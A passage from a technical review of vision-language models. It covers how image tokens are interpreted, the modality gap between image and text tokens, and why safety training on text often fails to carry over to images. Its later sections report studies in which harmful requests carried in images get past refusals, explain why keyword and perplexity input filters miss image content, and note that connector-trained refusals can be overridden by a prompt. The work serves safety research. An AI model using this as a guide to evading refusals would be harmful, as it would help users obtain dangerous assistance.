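Replacing the three-layer MLP with a single matrix made almost no difference to how closely the image tokens resembled text. The training task mattered much more. When the connector was trained only to help the model classify whether an object was in the top or bottom half of the image, most of the resemblance disappeared, and the words that still matched were generic ones such as "upper" and "background". A linear map can produce image tokens that resemble text, but it seems to do so because training on captioning favors such tokens.

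Image tokens at the input tended to be closest to stored text vectors from the language model's middle layers. With SigLIP as the image encoder, most of the nearest matches for OLMo-7B came from layer 8. For Qwen2-7B, most came from layer 16 at every stage of processing. This is probably because the encoder has already combined information from across the image, whereas a word's input embedding is the same in every sentence. The similarity to middle-layer vectors may help explain why LiMBeR could connect two frozen models with one matrix.

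Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, found further evidence for this. They trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 in which the image tokens skipped the language model's first few layers. Versions that skipped about five layers averaged 52.9 to 53.3, compared with 52.7 for the original.

They also used a much stricter test of interpretability, checking whether the vocabulary embeddings nearest to a patch inside an object's annotated box included the object's name. Only about 2% of these patches passed at the input, and about 10% passed after layer 7. This is compatible with the higher figures from LatentLens, since a patch of fur can match "brown" or "animal" without matching "dog".

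A match with text doesn't show that the language model uses the matching information. *LatentLens* did not test whether interpretable tokens affect the model's answers more than others. Its descriptions come from the Visual Genome dataset and are mostly phrases about objects, which may favour nouns and make specialised images look less interpretable.

### Where visual concepts form

The language model's layers may build something like the concept of a dog from simpler features, rather than receive it from the connector. Neo, Ong and colleagues provided evidence for this in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024). They used the logit lens to decode LLaVA's image tokens into words and found that the words named objects in the corresponding patches, mainly in the later layers.

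Lee and colleagues got a similar result when they applied the logit lens to GLM-5.2 with their trained connector. In a picture of a dog on grass, "dog" began to score higher than "grass" on the dog's patches only in the middle layers. But with the Jacobian lens, "dog" already scored higher on the dog's patches at layer 12 of 78, while "grass" still scored higher on the grass patches.

They checked this on six photographs of dogs and six of cats, to make sure the result didn't come from a general preference for one word. From the first layer onwards, the Jacobian lens distinguished dogs from cats. The logit lens was unreliable until about layer 50, and until about layer 45 it favoured "dog" on patches showing cats. A linear probe on the connector's output separated object patches from background with an AUC of 0.96, and using vectors from later layers raised this by at most 0.03.

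Lee and colleagues conclude that the connector supplies the concepts and the language model only translates them into its vocabulary. The toy example shows how differing results from the two lenses can both be correct for the same model. The logit lens measures whether the information is already in the output layer's coordinates, while the Jacobian lens measures whether the remaining layers would put it there.

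Other work also suggests that the logit lens can miss information. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that even in layers 26 to 28 of one language model, the top tokens for image patches were often punctuation, articles or prepositions. After the researchers removed a component shared by text representations, the lens produced words such as "bench" and "refrigerator" for the same patches. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) found in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* that logit-lens maps often work poorly for Qwen2.5-VL. They got much sharper maps by training the model to give an object's name a high probability at the object's patches and a low one elsewhere. Ordinary next-token training does not require this, so a blurred map is weak evidence that the information is missing.

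The evidence for early concepts has limits too. Separating objects from background is much easier than identifying them, so the probe gives little evidence about the concept of a dog. The Jacobian lens includes the effect of the later layers, so it cannot show that these layers are unimportant. It does suggest that their effect is fairly simple in this case, because one direction per word, averaged over 23 images, was enough to distinguish new images.

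To test whether the model uses these directions, Lee and colleagues changed the image tokens. At one layer, they added the Jacobian direction for "cat" to the patches that showed a dog:

$$h_\ell' = h_\ell + 0.2\,\bar r_\ell\,\frac{v_{\text{cat},\ell}}{\lVert v_{\text{cat},\ell}\rVert},$$

where $\bar r_\ell$ is the average norm of the changed tokens. They tried 24 combinations of image and layer. In 22 to 24 of them, depending on the test, the logit for "cat" overtook the one for "dog", and the written answers changed to "cat" as well. The model still described the animal's colour correctly in 11 of 12 cases. Adding a random direction or the output row for "cat" changed the answer in at most one case, and adding the Jacobian direction to the question's tokens changed none.

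This is good evidence that GLM-5.2 uses the Jacobian directions, but the result did not hold for smaller models. With Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the same intervention changed at most one answer in 12, and the Jacobian lens distinguished dogs from cats poorly in the early layers. All these models answered correctly on the original images. They may represent animals differently, or the lens may work less well on them.

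Fan and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 whose language model had no attention among image tokens. Its score on general questions stayed at 58.7, but its score on tasks that involve locating objects fell from 54.0 to 37.2. Much of what a model needs to name an object can therefore arrive through the connector, while locating one depends more on how the language model's layers process the image tokens.

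### The gap between image and text tokens

Image tokens and text tokens occupy different regions of the language model's vector space, a separation called the modality gap. One way to measure it is to average the image tokens and the text tokens separately at each layer, then calculate the cosine between the two averages. In GLM-5.2, Lee and colleagues found a cosine of 0.02 at the input, so the averages were almost at right angles. The cosine rose to 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 at layer 77.

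Image and text tokens can still be distinguishable when their cosine similarity is high. The vectors $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ have a cosine of 0.98, but the second coordinate separates them perfectly. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues plotted GLM-5.2's tokens along the directions in which they varied most, image and text tokens overlapped partly at the last layer but remained largely separable.

At the input, individual image tokens didn't resemble individual words either. Lee and colleagues subtracted the mean embedding and found that an image token's highest cosine similarity with any word embedding averaged 0.059, compared with 0.057 for random vectors of the same length. The nearest vocabulary embedding is therefore almost useless for interpreting this model's image tokens, although it gave interpretable words for 34 to 62% of image tokens at the input in the OLMo models that *LatentLens*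 tested.

Since GLM-5.2 still uses these tokens successfully, a developer can't judge a connector by how closely its output resembles word embeddings.

### What the connector loses or rearranges

*Lost in Embeddings* measures changes in the connector in two ways. The first is to check whether images that are similar before projection are still similar afterwards. For each image $x$, the researchers find the $k$ most similar images using the encoder's features, $\mathcal N_{\text{before}}(x,k)$, and again using the connector's output, $\mathcal N_{\text{after}}(x,k)$. The overlap is

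$$R(x,k)=\frac{\lvert \mathcal N_{\text{before}}(x,k)\cap\mathcal N_{\text{after}}(x,k)\rvert}{k}.$$

Neighbour overlap is the share of an image's nearest neighbours that stay the same after projection. If two of three stay the same, the overlap is 0.67. In tests on three sets of images, LLaVA and Idefics2 kept about half of the neighbours, while Qwen2.5-VL kept just over 10%.

The researchers then tested whether this made the representations worse. Using photographs of 200 bird species, they measured how often an image's five nearest neighbours included a bird of the same species.

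| Model | Connector | Neighbours kept | Same species found, before | Same species found, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Two-layer MLP | 40% | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| Idefics2 | Resampler | 39% | 30.8% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Merging and MLP | 8% | 11.7% | 26.4% |

Qwen2.5-VL kept the fewest neighbours, but its connector more than doubled the success rate, so low overlap is not always bad. The researchers suggest that training the encoder along with the rest of the model had changed the encoder's features, and that merging patches produced more meaningful vectors.

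Low overlap doesn't even require a loss of information. For a linear projection, the squared distance between two projected features is

$$\lVert Wz_1-Wz_2\rVert^2=(z_1-z_2)^\top W^\top W(z_1-z_2),$$

so the matrix can stretch some differences more than others. Take three features at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$. The second is the nearest neighbour of the first. If $W$ triples the first coordinate and leaves the other alone, the second moves to $(3,0)$, and the third becomes the nearest. Dividing by three would recover the original features exactly.

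The second method tests recovery directly. The researchers trained a separate network $f$ to reconstruct the encoder's features from the image tokens $H$, and measured the error at each patch $i$:

$$\lVert z_i-f(H)_i\rVert^2.$$

On COCO photographs, the average error was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL. These numbers are hard to compare because LLaVA's reconstruction network was an MLP and the others were transformers. When the researchers tried a transformer for LLaVA, the error on other image sets was about four times as high as with the MLP. They acknowledge they can't tell whether an error comes from the connector or from a reconstruction network that failed to learn.

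Comparing images within one model is more informative. LLaVA's captions scored 87.0 for the quarter of COCO images with the lowest reconstruction errors and 74.0 for the quarter with the highest. For Idefics2, the scores were 66.1 and 40.8. Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relationship between reconstruction error and caption score.

On questions about photographs taken by blind people, LLaVA was also less accurate when the patches needed for the answer had high errors. When asked for the fifth number in one picture, it answered "18" instead of "8". Patches showing the 8 were among the ten with the highest errors. But the correlations were weak, and a hard image could cause both a high error and a wrong answer.

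With a linear projection, no reconstruction network is necessary, because $z=(W^\top W)^{-1}W^\top(h-b)$ whenever the columns of $W$ are linearly independent. A more useful check is how strongly the matrix passes on different directions. The singular value decomposition writes it as

$$W=\sum_i s_i\,a_i v_i^\top,$$

where the $v_i$ are perpendicular directions of length one in the encoder's space, and the $a_i$ are the same in the language model's space. The projection multiplies the part of a feature along $v_i$ by $s_i$. If one $s_i$ is 10 and another is 0.01, a detail in the second direction becomes a thousand times fainter relative to one in the first. It is still recoverable in exact arithmetic, but rounding may blur it, and the language model may not respond to such a small difference.

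### Tokens that carry little about the image

Not every image token is equally informative. Fan and colleagues sorted LLaVA-1.5's image tokens into three groups:

- **Sink tokens** are nearly identical from image to image. Some have very large norms in the vision encoder, and others attract a lot of attention inside the language model.
- **Dead tokens** also vary little between images, but they receive little attention. They make up about 30% of the total.
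- **Alive tokens** are the remaining 60% or so. They vary with the image and lie closer to the text embeddings.

Removing the sink tokens barely changed the average score, from 52.7 to 52.8. Removing the dead tokens raised it to 53.7, whereas removing the same number of other tokens at random lowered it to 50.1. Most of the gain came from tasks that involve locating objects.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike*, found that sorting new tokens by their nearest vocabulary embedding mislabelled many sink tokens as alive. Comparing each token with the average of each group worked better. Even the alive tokens formed a cluster clearly separate from text.

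Kim and colleagues also tested three methods that remove half of the image tokens to reduce computation. Protecting alive tokens from removal improved average results by 1.1 to 1.3%. With one method, DivPrune, protecting dead tokens also improved results by 0.9%. Dead tokens may therefore affect how the model processes the others, even if they carry little information about the image. Both studies grouped tokens mainly using LLaVA-1.5, so the proportions may differ in other models.

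### When the language model uses the image

Information can reach the language model and still have little effect on the answer. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) studied this in PaliGemma, which has a linear projection and 18 language-model layers. The paper suggests that the model first processes the text and draws on the image only near the end. Attention from the final token to the image was low in most layers and peaked at layer 16.

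In their main experiment, Shanbhag and colleagues saved vectors from layers 2 to 4 and used them to replace the vectors at layers 15 to 17. They measured the change in the output with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Replacing image vectors gave an average divergence of 0.20, compared with 34.23 for text vectors. They conclude that image vectors change little between layers while text vectors change a lot.

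The comparison is less clear than it looks. The text positions include the last one, which directly produces the next token, so overwriting it is bound to disrupt the output. Replacing image vectors this late can affect the output only if later layers still use them. A small effect could mean that the vectors had hardly changed, or that the model had already extracted the relevant information from them. Replacing them in the middle layers had a larger effect, 0.89, which fits the second explanation.

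Most tests also used only 100 to 200 images. When the researchers switched off the 20 attention heads that attended most to the image, the share of captions judged accurate fell from 83% to 66%. The share of answers to questions judged accurate stayed at 68%, and it was 72% with five or ten heads switched off. With 100 images, a share of about 70% has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so the rise from 68% to 72% could easily be chance.

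*Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal, 2026) gives broader evidence, from models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, that image tokens stabilise early. Replacing later image vectors with earlier ones, even across many layers, left the meaning of captions almost unchanged, but doing the same with text vectors changed it more.

They then removed the image tokens completely after a chosen layer. Removing them fairly early did little harm to single-token answers, but captions got much worse unless the image tokens stayed until the later layers. This makes sense because each new word of a caption may depend on a different part of the picture. The image vectors may need little further processing, but the model must still be able to attend to them.

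### A checking procedure

A developer can use these methods to find out why a model misses a particular detail, such as the number of chairs. The best place to start is the encoder's features. The probes need separate training and test images, with a few hundred for testing if small differences matter.

The last check in the table changes the input to see whether the answer changes. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes such a test at the connector's output. The researchers replaced the tokens of an object's patches with an average image token, calculated over many images, which removes the content but keeps a typical vector in each position. In all three models they tested, this harmed both naming and locating the object, especially locating.

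| Check | If the result is good | If the result is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe for the detail on the encoder's features | The encoder records the detail in a form that a linear projection can pass on. | Try features from another layer or another encoder. The detail may also be spread over several patches, which a probe on single patches would miss. |
| Train the same probe on the image tokens | The detail reaches the language model. If answers are still wrong, train the connector further on questions about it, or train the language model too. | For a linear projection, look for very small singular values. For an MLP or a connector that merges patches, the detail may be lost. |
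| Find the nearest contextual text representations, and compare with a barely trained connector | The image tokens resemble text about the picture. | This is inconclusive, because a useful token need not resemble text. |
| Replace the relevant patches with an average image token, then replace the same number of other patches | If only the first change affects the answer, the model relies on the relevant patches. | If neither affects it, the model is probably guessing from the question or the rest of the scene. |

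## Why safety training on text may not reach images

A model that can name what a picture shows may not refuse a harmful request that depends on the picture. Developers usually train a language model to refuse harmful text requests before they connect the image encoder.

### What training on text leaves open

Suppose $D$ is a set of text prompts $x$, each with a desired response $y$, which is a refusal for a harmful prompt and an answer for a harmless one. Supervised safety training minimises

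$$-\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log p_\theta\big(y \mid E[x_1],\dots,E[x_n]\big),$$

where $E[x_i]$ is the row of the embedding table for token $x_i$. Every prompt vector in this sum is a row of the table. A vocabulary of 32,000 entries allows $32{,}000^n$ prompts of $n$ tokens, which is a huge number but a finite one. An image token $Wz+b$ can lie anywhere in a continuous region and will almost never coincide with a row. No term of the loss contains it, so the loss has the same value whether the model would refuse a harmful photograph or help with what it shows. Preference training uses a different formula, but its text prompts come from the same table.

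In a toy model with two-dimensional vectors, suppose the model refuses whenever the score

$$r(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$$

is positive. Harmful words have the embedding $(1,0)$ and harmless words $(-1,0)$. Training on text can set $w_1=1$, but it never changes $w_2$, because the second coordinate of every word is zero. Image tokens carry the same distinction in the first coordinate but have a 3 in the second, so a harmful image is $(1,3)$ and a harmless one $(-1,3)$.

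| Value of $w_2$ | Score of harmful image | Score of harmless image | Behaviour on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | Refuses only the harmful one |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | Answers both |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | Refuses both |

All three models behave identically on text. The toy example is exaggerated, because real word embeddings vary in every direction and would completely determine a linear score. But a transformer is nonlinear, and its outputs at a finite set of points don't determine its outputs elsewhere.

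In real models, adding an image can also raise or lower refusal rates. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, added a blank image to openly harmful text requests. Refusals fell from 90.7% to 85.2% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and rose from 85.6% to 95.6% in Qwen3-VL-2B. A blank image has no content to recognise, so the presence of image tokens alone must have changed the refusal rates.

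Refusals may still carry over to images. Safety training covers only a tiny part of all possible text, yet models refuse harmful requests in wordings they have never encountered. Image tokens might be similar enough to text for refusals to extend to them too. *LatentLens* matched most image tokens to words in context, and in GLM-5.2 the tokens became more like text in the later layers. If refusals are determined in late enough layers, harmful image content may resemble text by the time it reaches them.

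If safety training on text carries over better to image features that resemble text, models with a smaller modality gap should be safer. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.71 between the gap and the rate of unsafe answers, though only across a handful of models.

Ordinary connector training doesn't extend the language model's safety training to images. Its data contain few harmful images, and the correct output for a captioning example is always a description, never a refusal.

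Two common filters for text prompts also miss the image. One searches the prompt for forbidden words, but the image appears there only as a repeated placeholder. The other flags improbable prompts using the model's probability for each input token, but the model assigns no probabilities to image tokens. Filters on the model's answer still work, since the answer is text.

### Three ways to lose a refusal

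Three problems can cause a model to help with a harmful request that involves an image. In a **recognition failure**, the model doesn't identify what the image shows or why it matters. In a **trigger failure**, the model identifies both but answers anyway. In **erosion**, fine-tuning on images has weakened refusals in general, so the model would also answer the same request in text.

Three refusal rates on equivalent requests help to separate them. Let $r_L$ be the rate for the original language model on text, $r_T$ the rate for the vision-language model on the same text, and $r_I$ its rate when an image carries the harmful part. Then

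$$r_L-r_I=(r_L-r_T)+(r_T-r_I).$$

The first bracket measures erosion. The second measures the extra loss from moving the content into an image, which can come from either of the other two causes. Asking the model in a separate conversation what the image shows and whether the request is harmful can help distinguish them. A correct reply suggests a trigger failure but doesn't prove it, because a direct question may lead the model to detect content it would otherwise have missed.

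Refusal rates on text prompts are worth measuring even when the concern is images. *Text2VLM* (2025) reports that LLaVA and VILA models refused fewer harmful prompts in multimodal form than as text, but on several datasets they already refused too few of the text versions.

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured all three rates in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*. They collected 20,531 images of subjects such as weapons, blood and alcohol, and used LLaVA-NeXT to caption each one, so that the same content existed as an image and as text. They then told each model to describe the harmful content and counted how often it refused to produce a harmful response. The table gives these rates as percentages for two of the seven subjects.

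| Vision-language model | Subject | Original language model, text | Vision-language model, text | Vision-language model, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | Guns | 52.5 | 51.9 | 2.0 |
| InstructBLIP | Guns | 39.5 | 39.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Guns | 86.4 | 86.9 | 5.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Alcohol | 32.5 | 32.0 | 0.3 |
| InstructBLIP | Alcohol | 21.6 | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Alcohol | 85.1 | 83.3 | 5.5 |

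Nearly all of the loss came from the change to images, with almost no erosion. For Qwen-VL-Chat on guns, the total loss of 80.7 points consists of −0.5 points from erosion and 81.2 points from the change to images. InstructBLIP's developers kept its language model frozen, so erosion could not have occurred, yet its refusals on images also disappeared.

Whether a model should decline to describe a photograph of a beer is debatable, but the comparison only requires the caption and the picture to have the same content. A caption may state the objectionable part more bluntly than the picture does. This could explain some of the gap, though hardly a fall from 87% to 6%.

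### Erosion of refusals on text

Other measurements showed a substantial loss of safety. In *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) compared three vision-language models with the language models they were built from, and labelled 1,800 responses by hand. All three vision-language models gave more harmful answers. LLaVA-1.5's rate of harmful answers was 6 percentage points higher than Vicuna's on plain questions, a difference of only two or three answers out of 40, and 27.5 points higher on prompts designed to get around refusals.

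*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) reports that the rate of unsafe answers on the text benchmark XSTest rose from 9.5% for Vicuna-7B to 26.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The rate was 31.0% with low-rank updates instead of full fine-tuning, so limiting the size of the update did not protect refusals.

Harmful examples in the image data might have caused this. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* by removing every example whose text or image a safety classifier flagged. They then gave LLaMA-2 Chat 7B the usual LLaVA training. They also trained Tulu-2 7B, which had no earlier preference training, then gave it safety preference training on text alone or on images with text. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. All figures are percentages.

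| Model | Attack success, text | Attack success, images | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 Chat, original | 10.4 | – | 68.0 |
| LLaMA-2 Chat after visual training | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 |
| Tulu-2 after visual training | 64.7 | 95.4 | 14.4 |
| The same, plus preference training on text | 40.9 | 90.8 | 18.8 |
| The same, plus preference training on images and text | 19.5 | 14.0 | 42.0 |

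Attack success on text rose fivefold even with filtered data. Part of this increase looks like a general shift towards answering. LLaMA-2 Chat refused 68% of XSTest's harmless questions, many of which sound dangerous, before visual training and under 20% afterwards. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 91.2% of the harmless questions, compared with 74.0% for Vicuna. LLaVA's instruction data consist almost entirely of questions that get an answer, and training on such data could weaken refusals even without images.

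This may also explain why Xu, Pang and colleagues found so little erosion. LLaMA-2 Chat started with unusually strong refusals, and Lee, Kim and colleagues tested it largely on WildJailbreak, a set of difficult adversarial prompts. Describing a caption is a much easier case. Fine-tuning may remove refusals of less obvious requests but leave refusals of obvious ones intact.

The Tulu-2 rows are the most direct test of the coverage argument. Safety training on text lowered attack success by 23.8 points on text and by only 4.6 on images. Training that included images lowered it by 81.4 points on images. The two preference datasets also differ in their requests and responses, so modality may not explain the whole difference. The text and image tests contain different requests too, so the gap between 54.4% and 96.2% for LLaMA-2 Chat doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

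### Recognising harm without refusing

In Xu, Pang and colleagues' experiment, LLaVA-NeXT wrote the captions from the images. LLaVA-NeXT is another name for LLaVA-1.6, so a model of the same family could describe what the images showed. LLaVA-1.6 declined about half of the gun captions but almost none of the gun photographs, and a failure to recognize the guns is unlikely to explain most of that difference.

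They looked for the cause inside the models. The logit lens gives a probability $P_j(k)$ for every word $k$ after layer $j$, and

$$\log\frac{P_j(k)}{P_{j-1}(k)}$$

measures how much layer $j$ raised it. They located the start of a refusal at the first layer where a word such as "sorry" rose more than any other. Blocking attention to the harmful words around these layers reduced refusals more than blocking it elsewhere, so the layers do seem to matter. The vectors for an image and its caption didn't match well there. Xu, Pang and colleagues conclude that image content reaches these layers in a form they can't assess the way they assess text.

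*V-DEAL* (2026) reports a similar pattern for video. For each layer, the researchers calculated a refusal direction, the average vector for refused inputs minus the average for other inputs. They then measured how strongly new inputs pointed in that direction. A harmful video with a harmless question scored higher than a harmless question alone, but usually lower than a harmful question in text, so the video's content moved the model toward refusal but often not far enough to cause one.

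Fine-tuning can also make a model comply with harmful requests even when it still recognizes the risk. *Streaming Tax* (Yang, Chen and Wang, 2026) compared six models fine-tuned for live video with the models they came from, using the same recorded videos. Average scores on three tests of video understanding fell by less than three points. Attack success on openly harmful requests about videos rose by 18.7 points on average, although it fell in one model. In some cases the fine-tuned model identified the same risk as its predecessor but gave the help its predecessor had refused. Attack success fell again when the models received the videos as live streams, but mostly because they left requests unanswered, including harmless ones.

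Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Awareness Injection*, place the fault earlier, at the connector. Using two sets of harmful image prompts, they measured the cosine similarity between Qwen2-VL's image tokens at every layer and the embeddings of words such as "violence" and "illegal". The image tokens were less similar to these words when the model gave a harmful answer than when it refused, which they call "risk signal dilution". They argue that the language model can already recognize unsafe content, but that the projector places the image tokens too far from the words that express it.

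The layer-by-layer results give little support to the idea that the projector is at fault. The difference between the two groups was marginal in the early layers, which are closest to the projector's output, and became clear only in later layers, so it could arise in the language model. The groups also differ in more than the outcome, because a blatantly violent picture would probably both resemble the word "violence" more and get more refusals. Low similarity to word embeddings is also weak evidence that information is missing, as GLM-5.2's image tokens showed.

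Changing the tokens would be a stronger test. Wang, Chen and colleagues add the unsafe directions to any image token $h$ that already resembles them:

$$h' = h+\sum_k s_k\,\frac{u_k}{\lVert u_k\rVert},$$

where $s_k$ is the cosine similarity and the sum covers the words for which it passes a threshold. They report that this lowered average attack success on MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests with images, from 49.4% to 3.6% for LLaVA-1.6-7B, and hardly affected general ability. If so, the language model could already refuse these requests and needed only a clearer signal.

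These results call for caution. In an example in the paper, the similarity for fraud is 0.08, so the added vector has a norm of 0.08. Image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, one of the models tested, have an average norm of about 57, and it is hard to see how such a small change could have so large an effect. The results for DeepSeek-VL are even odder. The defence cuts attack success to 15.3% of its original value in every category and for every type of image, for example from 2.3% to 0.35% and from 50% to 7.65%. The four competing defences also show fixed ratios. Separate measurements would not normally produce this pattern, so the figures are weak evidence.

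The same paper's results without any defence suggest that the problem varies widely between models. Qwen3-VL-8B had an average attack success rate of 7.5% on MM-SafetyBench, compared with 49.4% for the older LLaVA-1.6-7B.

### Evidence that images and text share a refusal mechanism

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested ten recent models on 472 harmful requests, presented in several ways. One was a plain text request. Others put the harmful content in an image, as either a picture or written words, and paired it with the same neutral text instruction to list the steps of the activity shown. The table gives refusal rates in per cent for seven of the models.

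| Model | Harmful text, no image | Neutral text, harmful picture | Neutral text, image of harmful words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

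Refusal rates in the text column are high partly because the researchers chose requests that models tend to refuse as text. Even so, some models refused harmful pictures almost as reliably, though none of the 2024 models came close. Those that did may have had safety training on images, so their results don't necessarily mean that text training transferred.

The last column complicates the coverage argument. An image of written words passes through the same encoder and connector as a photograph, and its tokens are just as absent from the embedding table. Yet all ten models refused it more often than the picture, so being outside the embedding table evidently does not prevent refusal. Once the model has read the words, their content seems to reach the mechanism it uses for text. Part of the difference may also be that the model recognizes a request more easily when it is written out than when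 it must be inferred from a picture.

To find that mechanism, Li, Zhang and colleagues searched for individual neurons that cause refusals:

1. They recorded activations on harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it answered, and kept the neurons that best distinguished the two.
2. They replaced each neuron's activation on harmful prompts with its average on harmless ones. A neuron counted if this lowered the probability of refusal words clearly more than the same change did in 300 control neurons.
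3. They held the confirmed neurons at their harmless averages and searched twice more, to catch backup neurons that take over when others fall silent.

With text prompts, the search found 48 to 130 neurons per model. With 2,417 harmful images and the neutral instruction, it found zero to nine. Replacing the activations of the text neurons lowered the average refusal rate from 92% to 49% for openly harmful requests and from 65% to 46% for harmful pictures with neutral text. Replacing those of the visual neurons had no consistent effect.

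Neurons identified from text alone account for a good part of the refusals that pictures cause, which is evidence that refusals of text and pictures share a mechanism. However, most refusals of pictures remained without these neurons, and the search didn't find what produces those remaining refusals.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also argue that text safety occupies about five directions in the vector space, while visual safety needs at least 50. Their detailed results for Qwen2.5-VL are less clear. Removing one visual direction lowered the refusal rate by 30 points, compared with 5 for a random direction. Removing 50 lowered it by 53 points, compared with 25 for 50 random directions. The effect beyond that of random directions was therefore 25 points for one direction and 28 for 50, so removing just one produced nearly all of it. For text, this effect never exceeded five points. Their experiments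 changed only the language model, so they can't show whether the connector contributes to the problem.

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, give the best evidence that refusal on text can transfer. They calculated a refusal direction $\hat d$ from text prompts alone, in Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B. They then asked the models to caption safe and unsafe images, and strengthened whatever part of the vector $h$ already lay along that direction:

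$$h' = h+\alpha\,(h^\top\hat d)\,\hat d.$$

In most layers, using a direction learned without images made the models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones. The direction therefore carried some information about whether an image was safe.

But the models also refused many safe images. At one layer of Gemma 3, the change made it refuse 96.4% of them. The vectors for both safe and unsafe images pointed strongly towards refusal, much as in the toy model with $w_2=0.5$, where the second coordinate causes every image to be refused. D'Incà and colleagues estimated this common component by averaging the vectors for randomly coloured images, which have no meaningful content. When they subtracted the average, unsafe images lay nearer to refused text and safe ones nearer to accepted text. In the toy model, subtracting $(0,3)$ from both images similarly leaves $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, which the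 text-trained score classifies correctly.

Safety training on text can thus leave a usable distinction between harmful and harmless images without making the model act on it. D'Incà and colleagues measured this distinction at the last input position, after the language model had processed the image, so the connector's output may not contain it.

### Refusals trained into the connector alone

Freezing the language model preserves its safety training, but doesn't make it refuse harmful images. A developer might try to add this behavior by training only the connector, so that harmful images produce tokens that lead to a refusal.

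A linear projection is poorly suited to telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because it doesn't receive the user's question. A photograph of a kitchen knife gives the same image tokens whether the user asks how to sharpen it or how to hurt someone with it. The connector can make the model more likely to refuse questions about knives in general, but only the language model can take the user's question into account. An MLP applied to each patch has the same limit.

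Behaviour trained into the connector would also be easy to undo. Lee and colleagues, who connected an encoder to the frozen GLM-5.2, point out that whatever a connector conveys to a frozen language model acts like an instruction in the prompt. A stronger prompt can override it, so they consider any behavioural guarantee from such training weak.

The Qwen3 experiments didn't test refusals, but the suppressed reasoning in them is a similar case. A prompt that switched reasoning back on usually overrode the connector in the larger models, but seldom in the smaller ones. If refusals behave the same way, a safeguard in the connector would be easier to override in the larger, more capable models.

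## Training and testing a model for safe answers to images

A linear projection can't judge a request, but it can produce image tokens that lie closer to text, which makes the language model's existing refusals more likely to apply. Developers can also give the language model more safety training or intervene while it is running. Each approach has lowered the rate of harmful answers in some tests, but in many of those tests the wording of the request reveals the harm.

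### Bringing image tokens closer to text

Yang and colleagues found that models with a larger modality gap gave more unsafe answers, and they also tested whether shrinking the gap makes a model safer. They measured the gap by comparing the means and covariances of image and text tokens at every layer. The gap after the connector's first training stage correlated with the final rate of unsafe answers (0.78) and with the gap after fine-tuning (0.93). The first stage therefore seems to determine most of the gap, although these correlations come from only a few models.

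Their method, ReGap, adds a penalty to the captioning loss in that stage. If an image has tokens $h_1,\dots,h_m$ and its caption has embeddings $t_1,\dots,t_n$, the penalty is the average squared distance over all pairs. One can split it into three parts:

$$\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\lVert h_a-t_b\rVert^2=\lVert\bar h-\bar t\rVert^2+\frac1m\sum_{a=1}^{m}\lVert h_a-\bar h\rVert^2+\frac1n\sum_{b=1}^{n}\lVert t_b-\bar t\rVert^2,$$

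where the bars stand for averages. The last part doesn't depend on the connector. Training can therefore lower the penalty by moving the average image token towards the average caption embedding, or by making the image tokens more alike. Nothing in the penalty matches the patch that shows a dog to the word "dog". A linear projection could make the penalty very small by setting $W$ to zero and $b$ to an average text embedding, but every image would then produce the same tokens. The captioning loss prevents this, so the balance between the two losses matters. ReGap scales the penalty to the size of the captioning loss during a warm-up period and then keeps the scale fixed.

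Yang and colleagues tested ReGap on a LLaVA-1.5 model with a two-layer MLP connector. The average rate of unsafe answers over seven sets of harmful image prompts fell from 50.4% to 44.8%. Vicuna alone, given the requests as text, had a rate of 12.4%, so ReGap closed about a seventh of the difference. On harmful requests paired with related photographs, the rate fell from 68.3% to 52.0%, but on two of the other sets it hardly changed. ReGap needs no safety data and adds about 5% to training time. Recalculated from the individual scores, the average on ten tests of general ability fell by about half a point, although the averages printed in the paper differ by 1.1.

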